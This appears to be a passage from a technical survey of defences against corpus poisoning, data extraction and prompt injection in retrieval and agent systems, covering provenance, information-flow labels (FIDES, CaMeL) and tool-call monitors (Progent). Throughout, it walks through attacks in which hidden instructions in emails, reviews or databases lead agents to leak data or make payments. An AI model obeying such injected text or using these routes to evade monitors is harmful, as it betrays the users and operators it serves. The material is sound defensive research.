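Both systems rely on honest reports. An attacker could report the correct answer of sixteen weeks as wrong, and a trace-back system might then flag the handbook because it did produce that answer. The company should therefore check a passage's author and history before deleting it.

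Deleting an entire chunk may also remove useful text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the words within the chunk that caused a bad answer. It masks suspicious stretches of text in the logged context one at a time and reruns the model after each. If the error disappears, the masked words probably contributed to it. But if two passages are each enough to cause the error, masking only one of them won't remove it.

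Two other tools, *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025), search any long context for the texts that led to a bad output, whether or not those texts came from a corpus. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, which can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

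### Reader permissions

The reader list in each chunk's record matters because the retriever can usually search documents that a particular user may not open. Let R(c) be the set of people who may read chunk c. For a user u and a question q, a system can apply the permissions before the search or after it:

before: Top_k(q, {c ∈ D : u ∈ R(c)})

after: {c ∈ Top_k(q, D) : u ∈ R(c)}.

*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes labelling every document with its permitted roles and searching only the documents the user may read. The alternative is to fetch k chunks first and check permissions afterwards, but most of those chunks may be forbidden, which leaves the user with few results. This method is also less safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a finding by Namboothiri that it exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries.

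A second check just before the text reaches the model is still useful because the index holds a copy of the permissions, which may be out of date if someone recently changed teams. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends this check because ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the text.

None of this works if the recorded permissions are wrong. The same survey of protection research reports that some defences for graph-based retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents had randomly corrupted labels. Having a language model work out the permissions isn't yet a good substitute. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter on synthetic roles, which the paper describes as too low for deployment.

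### Extracting a private corpus through questions

If each user's search covers only documents she is allowed to read in full, the answers can't reveal much that she couldn't look up herself. But many services answer from documents that their users aren't allowed to read. For example, a hospital's public assistant might use patients' letters to describe common side effects without being allowed to reveal any individual letter.

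In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether the corpus contains a particular document. For example, finding a person's letter in a medical corpus would reveal that she was a patient. According to Xu and colleagues, one method asks questions that the system can answer only if it has the document, and another compares the document with the text the system generates. Extraction attacks recover the content itself. Some use instructions that make the model repeat its context. IKEA gathers knowledge without an explicit jailbreak, and RAGCRAWLER follows connections between documents and adapts its questions as it goes.

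Differential privacy limits what any output can reveal about one document. A randomised system M has this property with parameter ε if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in one document and any set of outputs S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the document is present can then guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, or about 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. Privacy loss adds up over repeated questions, so fifty answers at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 5, which raises the limit to over 99%. DP-SynRAG, one of the defences in the survey, avoids this accumulation by creating a differentially private copy of the corpus once and answering every question from the copy.

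This protection works for facts that many documents share, such as a common side effect. But if the parental leave rule appears only in the handbook, the system couldn't reliably give it, because its answers would have to be almost the same with and without the handbook.

### Authentic, mixed and summarised text

A signed document can still be wrong. If a personnel officer types six instead of sixteen, by mistake or on purpose, and signs the handbook, the false rule has valid provenance. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test of a system that admitted documents on provenance alone, in which attacks by an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence. The signature would at least help the company find the officer's other documents.

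A trusted website may carry comments from strangers. If the ingestion program records only the site's name, a comment is trusted as much as the article above it. The program should record who wrote each part, or treat the whole page as untrusted if it can't tell the parts apart. Most untrusted text is harmless, though. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, stresses that its trust label describes the channel through which a text arrived, not whether the text is malicious. In its main test, only the 360 poisoned memories were labelled untrusted, so the label identified them perfectly. Because that is unrealistic, the study also used corpora with mixed provenance.

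Splitting can put the end of the article and the first comment into one chunk. The simplest remedy is to start a new chunk wherever the author changes. Otherwise the record should list the author of each stretch of text, and the system should trust the chunk only as far as its least trusted author. If the parts have different readers, only people who may read all of them should receive the chunk. (Applying such rules to everything an agent computes during a run is the job of information-flow control.)

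Summaries are harder because they can repeat a document's content without its identifier. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that stores building regulations both as chunks and as a graph, with short descriptions extracted from the documents. A filter excluded the chunks of every document whose hash wasn't on an approved list. It blocked every poisoned chunk but not the poisoned descriptions, which accounted for all the attacks that still succeeded. The filter also excluded a genuine new amendment, because a hash can't distinguish a genuine document awaiting approval from a forgery. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, the amendment's wording still reached the model through descriptions. A system like this would need to record the source documents of every description and filter the descriptions too.

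Even that might not be enough for agents whose memory is a graph. The same study cites work by Fei and colleagues on such agents. An attacker can add a link that changes which records the agent retrieves. Each retrieved record is genuine, so checking the records won't reveal the attack. The links therefore need provenance too.

### Few defences at the source and few protected logs

Xu and colleagues' survey places 42 attack papers and 4 defence papers before retrieval. Two of the defence papers are about RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which start after an attack has succeeded. The others are D-RAG, which decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. These counts make systems look more exposed than they are, because the survey counts each paper only under its main stage, and filters and voting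 at later stages also work against planted documents. But filters and voting can't identify who planted a document or which past answers it affected.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. They also found no mention of protection against later changes to the log in the descriptions of logging systems they reviewed, though some of these systems may have it. They don't claim to cover the whole field.

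A well-known way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. If e_i is the i-th log entry and H is the hash function, the system stores

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i),

where ‖ joins two strings. Changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, who can then detect a rewritten history. The chain protects entries only after the harness has written them, so it can't show that they were accurate or that the harness logged every run.

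## Tracking trust and secrecy labels through an agent's run

Provenance records can help a company find out afterwards which document led an agent to a harmful action. Information-flow control uses similar records during the run, so the harness can stop the action before it happens. Each piece of data carries a label that records how far the system trusts it and who may read it. Ordinary code passes these labels on to everything the agent computes from the data and checks them before consequential tool calls. Since the model doesn't set the labels, an attacker can't change them with a cleverly worded email.

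### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* set out the underlying idea, which Costa and colleagues apply to agents. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Their join is U, so a summary that draws on both the staff handbook and a stranger's web page is untrusted. The simplest lattice for confidentiality has the labels public and secret, and anything computed from both public and secret data is secret.

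A more precise confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A smaller set of readers is more restrictive, so it comes higher in the order. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data. When a result draws on two documents, the join of their integrity labels is the union of the two sets of writers, because anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the result.

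Costa and colleagues combine an integrity label and a confidentiality label into a pair and join each part separately. A value z computed from x₁, …, xₙ gets the label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ).

A language model's output takes the join of the labels on all the messages and tool descriptions in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced it. The result of a tool call takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets this label too. If an agent saves a note after reading a stranger's email, the note will still be untrusted when the agent reads it a week later.

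### Two policies for tool calls

The harness compares the labels with a policy just before it runs a tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- Trusted action: a tool with consequences may run only if the decision to call it came from a trusted context. The policy can also require trusted arguments.
- Permitted flow: a tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If S is the data's set of readers and R is the set of recipients, this means R ⊆ S.

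The permitted-flow policy would have blocked the Gemini calendar leak, provided the harness knew who could see the new event.

The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop an injection from choosing the agent's action, such as deleting files or sending a colleague a misleading message. The trusted-action policy does prevent this, but it lets the user send private data to someone new, which is often what she wants. Security researchers call a design "robust declassification" if secret data can reach new readers only through decisions that an attacker can't influence.

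*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines the policies. Tools without consequences can always run, tools with consequences can run only in a trusted context, and tools that send data out can run if either policy is satisfied.

### Over-tainting

The basic planner copies every tool result into the history. Once labels are added, the history's label is the join of all its messages' labels, so it can only become more restrictive as the run continues. A single email from a stranger makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including tool calls unrelated to the email. This problem, called over-tainting, can make an agent safe but nearly useless.

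Costa and colleagues describe a possible remedy from Siddiqui and others, which identifies the messages that influenced the model's response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't read the other messages. But this doesn't help if the agent needs the untrusted email, as when it summarises a mailbox.

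### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. This privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work. A second, quarantined model can read untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores tool results in variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing their content.

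Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The privileged model requests the file, has the quarantined model summarise it, and requests that the summary be sent. Instructions hidden in the notes could corrupt the summary, but they couldn't add another tool call.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, implements this pattern with code. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the privileged model writes a Python program before it has seen any tool results. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks every tool call against security policies. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add new ones. The tool descriptions have to specify the exact format of the results, because the model writes code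 to process results it hasn't seen.

### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses a quarantined model, but it plans one step at a time and hides only data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It works as follows:

1. Code around each tool labels the fields of the result separately. For example, an email's timestamp may be trusted while its subject and body are not.
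2. The harness compares each field's label with the context's. If adding the field would make the context more restrictive, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can read the other fields as usual.
3. The planning model can use a variable as an argument in a tool call. The harness fills in the content just before the call, and the content keeps its own label.
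4. The planning model can also ask the quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable, which takes the join of the labels on the context and the variables used.
5. If the planning model has to see the content itself, it can inspect the variable. The content then enters the context, and the context takes on its label.
6. The harness checks every proposed tool call against the policy.

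Labeling a tool call separately from its arguments allows more precise policies. For example, a policy for sending messages can require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the message.

FIDES can also give the planning model a small amount of untrusted information without exposing that model to an attacker's wording. The planning model specifies a format for the quarantined model's answer, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. Constrained decoding enforces the format by preventing the quarantined model from generating tokens that don't fit it.

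The label then also includes the answer's type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom to choices from a list to free text. The policy can endorse an untrusted yes-or-no answer, or accept it as a basis for a consequential action, because one bit cannot hold an instruction.

An attacker may still control the answer, so the operator should endorse it only if neither possible answer would be dangerous. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so an attacker could convey more through a series of small choices, as with ZombieAgent's prebuilt links.

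### A Project X summary under both planners

Suppose Ann asks an agent to summarise her emails on Project X and send the summary to her manager, Ben, whose address is in the system message. Her mailbox contains a project update from Carla and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message mentions Project X and contains a hidden instruction to send him the top email in her mailbox. The system treats all email bodies as untrusted and permits only the sender and recipient of each email to read it.

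With the simple planner, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the system message and Ann's request | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| The model requests a search for Project X | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| The search returns Carla's email | U, {Ann, Carla} | U, {Ann, Carla} |
| The search also returns the stranger's email | U, {Ann, stranger} | U, {Ann} |
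| The model requests a message to Ben with the summary | U, {Ann} | The harness blocks the call |
| Alternatively, the model obeys the stranger and requests a message to him | U, {Ann} | The harness blocks the call |

The harness blocks both messages because the decision to send each one came from an untrusted context and the recipient isn't among the permitted readers. Ann's data is safe, but Ben doesn't get his summary. The harness would have blocked the message to Ben because of Carla's email alone, even without an attack.

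Under FIDES, the context remains trusted and public throughout:

| Step | Labels | What the planning model sees |
|---|---|---|
| It receives the system message and Ann's request | T, everyone | The full text |
| It requests a search for Project X | T, everyone | Its own request |
| The search returns both emails | U, {Ann, Carla} and U, {Ann, stranger} | The names of two variables |
| It asks the quarantined model to summarise them | Request: T, everyone. Summary: U, {Ann} | The name of a third variable |
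| It requests a message to Ben containing the third variable | Call and recipient: T, everyone. Message: U, {Ann} | The harness allows the call |
| The mail tool confirms delivery | U, {Ann} | The name of a fourth variable |

Ben isn't a permitted reader of the summary, so the call fails the permitted-flow policy. It passes the trusted-action policy because the decision and the recipient both come from trusted text. Ann chose to share the information with Ben without any influence from the stranger. The confirmation also goes into a variable, because a tool result takes on the labels of its arguments.

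The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The instruction could still make the summary empty or false, and Ben might act on it. The operator could require the message to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of untrusted emails.

### Tasks that depend on what the data contains

Hiding data works best when the agent can plan without seeing it. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with one final reply, solves it whatever the data contains. Let D be the possible starting states of the user's data, and S(d) the set of sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data independent if

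⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅.

Otherwise the task is data dependent. Some data-independent tasks also need the quarantined model to read text. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, and their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Kind of task | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data independent | Send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack | 26 |
| Data independent with a quarantined model | Summarise the top three emails and send the summary | 51 |
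| Data dependent | If one of the emails asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar | 20 |

Of the 20 data-dependent tasks, 16 are in the bank and Slack workplaces, so the cost of hiding data varies a lot between applications.

For the calendar task, the planning model has the quarantined model check whether any email requests a meeting, then inspects the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A stranger could add a meeting to the calendar, with details he chose, but he couldn't make the agent send a payment instead.

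Other tasks can't be reduced to such small answers. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent may have to read the list before it can plan. If the list is untrusted, reading it makes the context untrusted, and the harness then blocks any consequential action that needs a trusted context.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with attacks that used knowledge of the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner on GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner. Hiding data from the planning model therefore isn't enough if the model can inspect the data and then act freely.

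AgentDojo's automatic checks counted three successful attacks on FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues reached zero by reviewing these by hand and excluding cases where the harness had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only some text. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policies, though the policies may have allowed some actions an attacker wanted.

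The initial labels were also unusually good. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks targeted it. A company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

The main difference between the planners is how much useful work they can do under the policies. The table shows the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

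| Workplace | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When both had to follow the policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner, averaged over the four workplaces. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. But FIDES on GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected basic planner.

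FIDES did worse than the basic planner on the travel agency tasks. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked, so labels hardly restricted the basic planner. GPT-4o also made mistakes when using variables. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

Some of the failures were by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Because the file is untrusted, FIDES blocks the payment once the planning model has read it. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted.

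The tested version didn't use constrained decoding, because Costa and colleagues found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. It also hid only untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect confidentiality. The results are therefore evidence for variables and policy checks, but the endorsement of small answers wasn't tested.

### Planning with fewer approvals

When a call is blocked, the harness can ask the user for approval instead of ending the task. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, but people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore measure how many approval requests a defence avoids, as well as how many tasks the agent completes.

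The PRUDENTIA system extends FIDES by making the planning model take labels into account when it plans. The model receives each tool's policy and keeps track of its context's label. Before it inspects a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make next. This way, it can avoid reading untrusted data too early or unnecessarily.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an email rather than approve individual calls. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a trusted context, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

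The next table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that OpenAI's o3-mini completed without any approvals.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

When the agents could ask for approval as often as necessary, PRUDENTIA on the newer o4-mini completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals for its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

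Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. An endorsement depends more on this assumption than a single approval does, because it makes the whole email trusted. If the email contains white text on a white background, as in ShadowLeak, the user may endorse instructions she can't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest it should show the data's origin and labels.

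### Where each argument comes from

A label on the whole context is less precise than a record of where each argument came from. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains the amount and an instruction to send the money to account C. The agent has to take the amount from the invoice, but only the user should determine the recipient.

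AuthGraph, which Wang, Li and Tian (2026) present in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, turns this idea into explicit rules. A separate planning model, given only the user's request and the list of tools, specifies which tools the agent should call and where their important arguments may come from. In one example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has put a fake flight code in a hotel listing. The rules require flight codes to come from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't find the fake code in the search results, so it blocks the booking.

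On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. AuthGraph lets the agent read untrusted text, which avoids some of the drawbacks of hiding data. But it doesn't cover attacks that poison a permitted source, so a fake code in the flight search results would pass the source check.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a provenance graph with capabilities, which are limited permissions to perform particular actions. Just before a tool call, PACE traces the arguments through the data that the agent has read and looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect. It also checks whether the capabilities derived from the user's request allow the action. These capabilities can limit, for example, the resource, the arguments and the budget, and text written by the model can't extend them.

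Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately on a subset of AgentDojo cases, using the open model Qwen-3.8-27B. Each check reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but the path check alone also cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, since many legitimate calls use untrusted data. The share was 64.6% with the capability check alone and 67.2% with the full system.

The full system achieves this partly by letting the capability check restore calls that the path check blocked. This makes the tested version weaker than the certified one, which must keep untrusted and protected data from reaching the harmful effect. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the most successful group of attacks worked 0% to 8.1% of the time, depending on the model. An adaptive search found no successful attack in 30 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. The certified version's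 guarantee also requires complete source labels and covers only data flows visible in the tools' descriptions.

PROVISO, by contrast, learns to use provenance. It encodes trusted text, outside text, the proposed action and an alternative, marking each with its role. A trained network then estimates which action would have the better outcome. The alternative can be a refusal or another way to finish the task, such as paying account B instead.

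On AgentDojo, attacks against PROVISO succeeded 0.28% of the time, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks under attack. This version first ran both alternatives in a copy of the environment, but many real applications can't provide such a copy. Outside text also entered the network within the two alternatives without being separately marked as external, so the result is weak evidence that the provenance labels themselves help. Yan and colleagues fitted PROVISO separately to each benchmark and didn't test attacks adapted to it. A learned choice like this provides no guarantee, and the record of other learned defences under adaptive attack is a reason for caution.

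### Secrets that leak without an injection

Confidentiality labels can also help when nobody tries to change the agent's instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that must decide what to tell other people about their users or colleagues. In one attack, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. The assistant treats this as ordinary teamwork and writes someone's medical diagnosis into the document. In another, the attacker asks the assistant to clean up a list of real and invented records, and the entries it refuses to delete reveal which are real.

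These attacks work because the model first has to recognise that a request raises a privacy question. FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, labels each sensitive record with whose data it is, based on the record's provenance rather than the model's judgement. A program outside the model's context then checks every tool call that writes or shares data. In one test, this reduced the leak rate of the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%.

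FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals something from a protected record, because a paraphrase may share no words with the record. This model receives only the records and the proposed text, so the attacker's conversation can't influence it directly. FlowSeal isn't designed to stop prompt injection, and an agent that reads hostile documents would also need integrity labels.

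### Messages between agents

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. An orchestrator received a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It obtained the data from a database agent, had it summarised, and passed the summary to a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages.

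An attacker had placed an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put a summary containing the instruction into a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted text from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the attacker's instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

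Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two parts. The first is a written instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model can read and which may not depend on any tool result. The second is all data from tools, which travels separately in variables, together with its provenance. The interpreter enforces this separation rather than relying on the sending model to follow the rule.

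A test of multi-CaMeL covered five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents exploited the loss of labels between agents. But two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9% average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show any benefit for that model.

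The results on task completion are more informative about current models. In a separate benchmark for teams of agents, using CaMeL for each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to plan better around data they can't see, but they still complete fewer tasks with these defenses than without them.

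### Who assigns the first label

All these systems need someone to label the data when it first enters. The join can then carry the label through any number of steps, but it can't correct a mistake. The effect depends on which way the label is wrong:

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data marked as trusted | The system trusts every email that arrives through the company's server | An injection reaches the planning model and can trigger actions that pass the policy |
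| Trusted data marked as untrusted | The system treats the staff handbook like a stranger's web page | The harness blocks legitimate actions |
| Too many permitted readers | A private letter has the label of a public folder | The agent can send the letter to people who shouldn't see it |
| Too few permitted readers | The label leaves out someone who received a forwarded email | The harness may refuse to send her a summary of it |

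Labels that are too strict tend to get noticed because users complain when their tasks fail, but overly permissive ones may go unnoticed until an attack because all the checks appear to work.

Software can infer some labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although people may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which helps to identify a message from a colleague. This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the colleague's account, or if the colleague has pasted in text from a web page.

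Costa and colleagues also mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector approves it. This would let agents do more, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector. An attack that fooled the detector once would count as trusted text for the rest of the run.

Labels don't stop tool poisoning if tool descriptions count as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. An operator could label descriptions from unknown suppliers as untrusted. But the planning model needs to read the descriptions to choose a tool, so its context would become untrusted before it had done anything.

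Differences in labels or policies may also explain two conflicting results for FIDES on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Kolluri and colleagues marked everything written by site users as untrusted, and no attack on PRUDENTIA succeeded. They report similar results for FIDES. When Li and colleagues ran FIDES on the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 24% to 40% of the time, more often than against the unprotected agent. The two teams used different models, and each had to make its own adaptation of FIDES for the websites. A company that installs such a system would have to adapt it to its own tools and data, so it should test its labels and policies as carefully as the model.

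## Checking each tool call against a policy

Information-flow control requires a label on every piece of data an agent reads, and many applications don't have these labels. A simpler check examines only the tool call. For example, when a customer-service agent requests a refund, the harness can block the call if the amount exceeds a limit, without tracking what the agent has read.

Security engineers call a component that does this a reference monitor. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set three requirements for one, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents:

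- Always invoked: no action takes effect without passing the check.
- Tamper-proof: an attacker can't alter the monitor or its rules.
- Small enough to verify: people can examine the whole monitor and establish that it works.

A few hundred lines of code that compare arguments with rules can meet the last requirement, but a language model that judges tool calls can't, because nobody can examine its weights and determine how it will respond to every input.

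The rules usually follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, or denying everything that no rule allows. An agent that only summarises emails doesn't need a payment tool, and if the harness blocks that tool, no injection can make the agent pay anyone.

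### Rules about a call and rules about its origin

The harness can enforce a rule such as "refunds up to $50" using only the tool's name and arguments. To enforce "the order number must come from the customer's message", it must also track where the argument came from, as FIDES and AuthGraph do. Without that tracking, it can't distinguish a $40 refund that a customer wanted from one triggered by a hidden instruction.

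Rules about tool calls are popular because they are much easier to add to an existing agent than provenance tracking. Narisetty and colleagues point out that provenance is difficult to add afterwards because a monitor with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools can't observe how the model turned a stranger's text into an argument to a tool call.

### How Progent works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients or a pattern that a file name has to match. If P is the policy, the set of calls it allows is

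A(P) = {c : no forbid rule in P matches c, and at least one allow rule does}.

Progent blocks any tool call that its policy doesn't allow. A rule can also specify whether Progent then ends the run, asks the user, or sends the agent a message explaining the refusal so that it can try another way.

The organisation, the developer and the user can each write fixed rules that apply to every task, with an order of priority among them. A language model adds rules for each task. When it writes the initial policy, it sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so an injection in a document can't affect that policy.

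The agent often learns during the task that it needs other permissions, so the model may also propose changes after a tool call. At this point the attacker's text can influence the proposal. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ allows and the old one doesn't. If there is none, then

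A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and the change takes effect automatically. Lowering a refund limit from $50 to $30 is an example. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds.

Shi and colleagues prove from this that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, whatever the model reads. The proof doesn't show that the initial set was right or that the approver will refuse a harmful change. Under the combined policy, a call that a fixed rule forbids stays forbidden, but the task rules determine what happens to calls that no fixed rule mentions. *Progent* is therefore not quite correct in stating that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do.

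Progent can run inside the agent's code or as a separate proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it can't check calls to any built-in tools that the agent runs directly.

### A refund policy at work

Suppose a customer, Maria, tells an online shop's agent that the lamp from her order 1182 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The rules below are a simplified version of what Progent might use.

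| Rule | Author |
|---|---|
| Forbid a refund when the amount is over $50, and ask an employee instead | The shop |
| Allow reading any product page | The shop |
| Allow looking up an order when its number is 1182 | The model, from Maria's request |
| Allow a refund when the order number is 1182 | The model, from Maria's request |

The agent looks up the order and finds that the lamp cost $38. The model proposes to limit the refund to that amount, and the change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. The agent then opens the lamp's product page to check the warranty. An attacker has posted a review there with a hidden instruction to refund $45 for his own order, number 7730.

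| Requested call | Where the request came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 for order 1182 | Maria | Runs, because the order and the amount match the task's rule |
| Refund $45 for order 7730 | The review | Blocked, because no rule allows a refund for this order |

The instruction might also cause the model that writes the rules to add order 7730. The solver would detect that the new policy allows more than the old one and request approval. If an employee approved the change, the attacker would get the money, since $45 is below the shop's limit.

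This policy has other gaps. If the review falsely claimed that the shop refunds only $5 for broken lamps, the agent might request a $5 refund for order 1182, and the rules would allow it. A rule requiring the amount to come from the order record would block it. The rules also check each call separately, so they would allow the same $38 refund twice unless an update removed the permission or the refund tool rejected duplicates. Progent also assumes an honest user. If Maria is lying about the lamp, the model will still write rules that suit her request, and only the shop's fixed rules limit the loss.

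The shop should also write its limit as a prohibition, as it does here. If a fixed rule allowed all refunds up to $50, Progent would apply that rule without checking the narrower rules for Maria's task, and the attacker's $45 refund would go through.

### Progent's results and a small reproduction

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues left out two injection tasks that only try to make the agent prefer a different hotel. Booking either hotel is a legitimate call, so rules of this kind can't stop such an attack.

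The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Progent automatically approved every policy change, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore never stopped anything, and the figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with the initial rules and no updates. They never succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed this reviewer would reject malicious recipients and never allow unrestricted payments. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

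*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people easily get wrong. In the refund example, if the shop forgot to set a limit, the theorem would still hold, but for a policy that allows calls the shop meant to block.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary and already authorised step, to try to get the model to add it to the policy. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

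| Workplace | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
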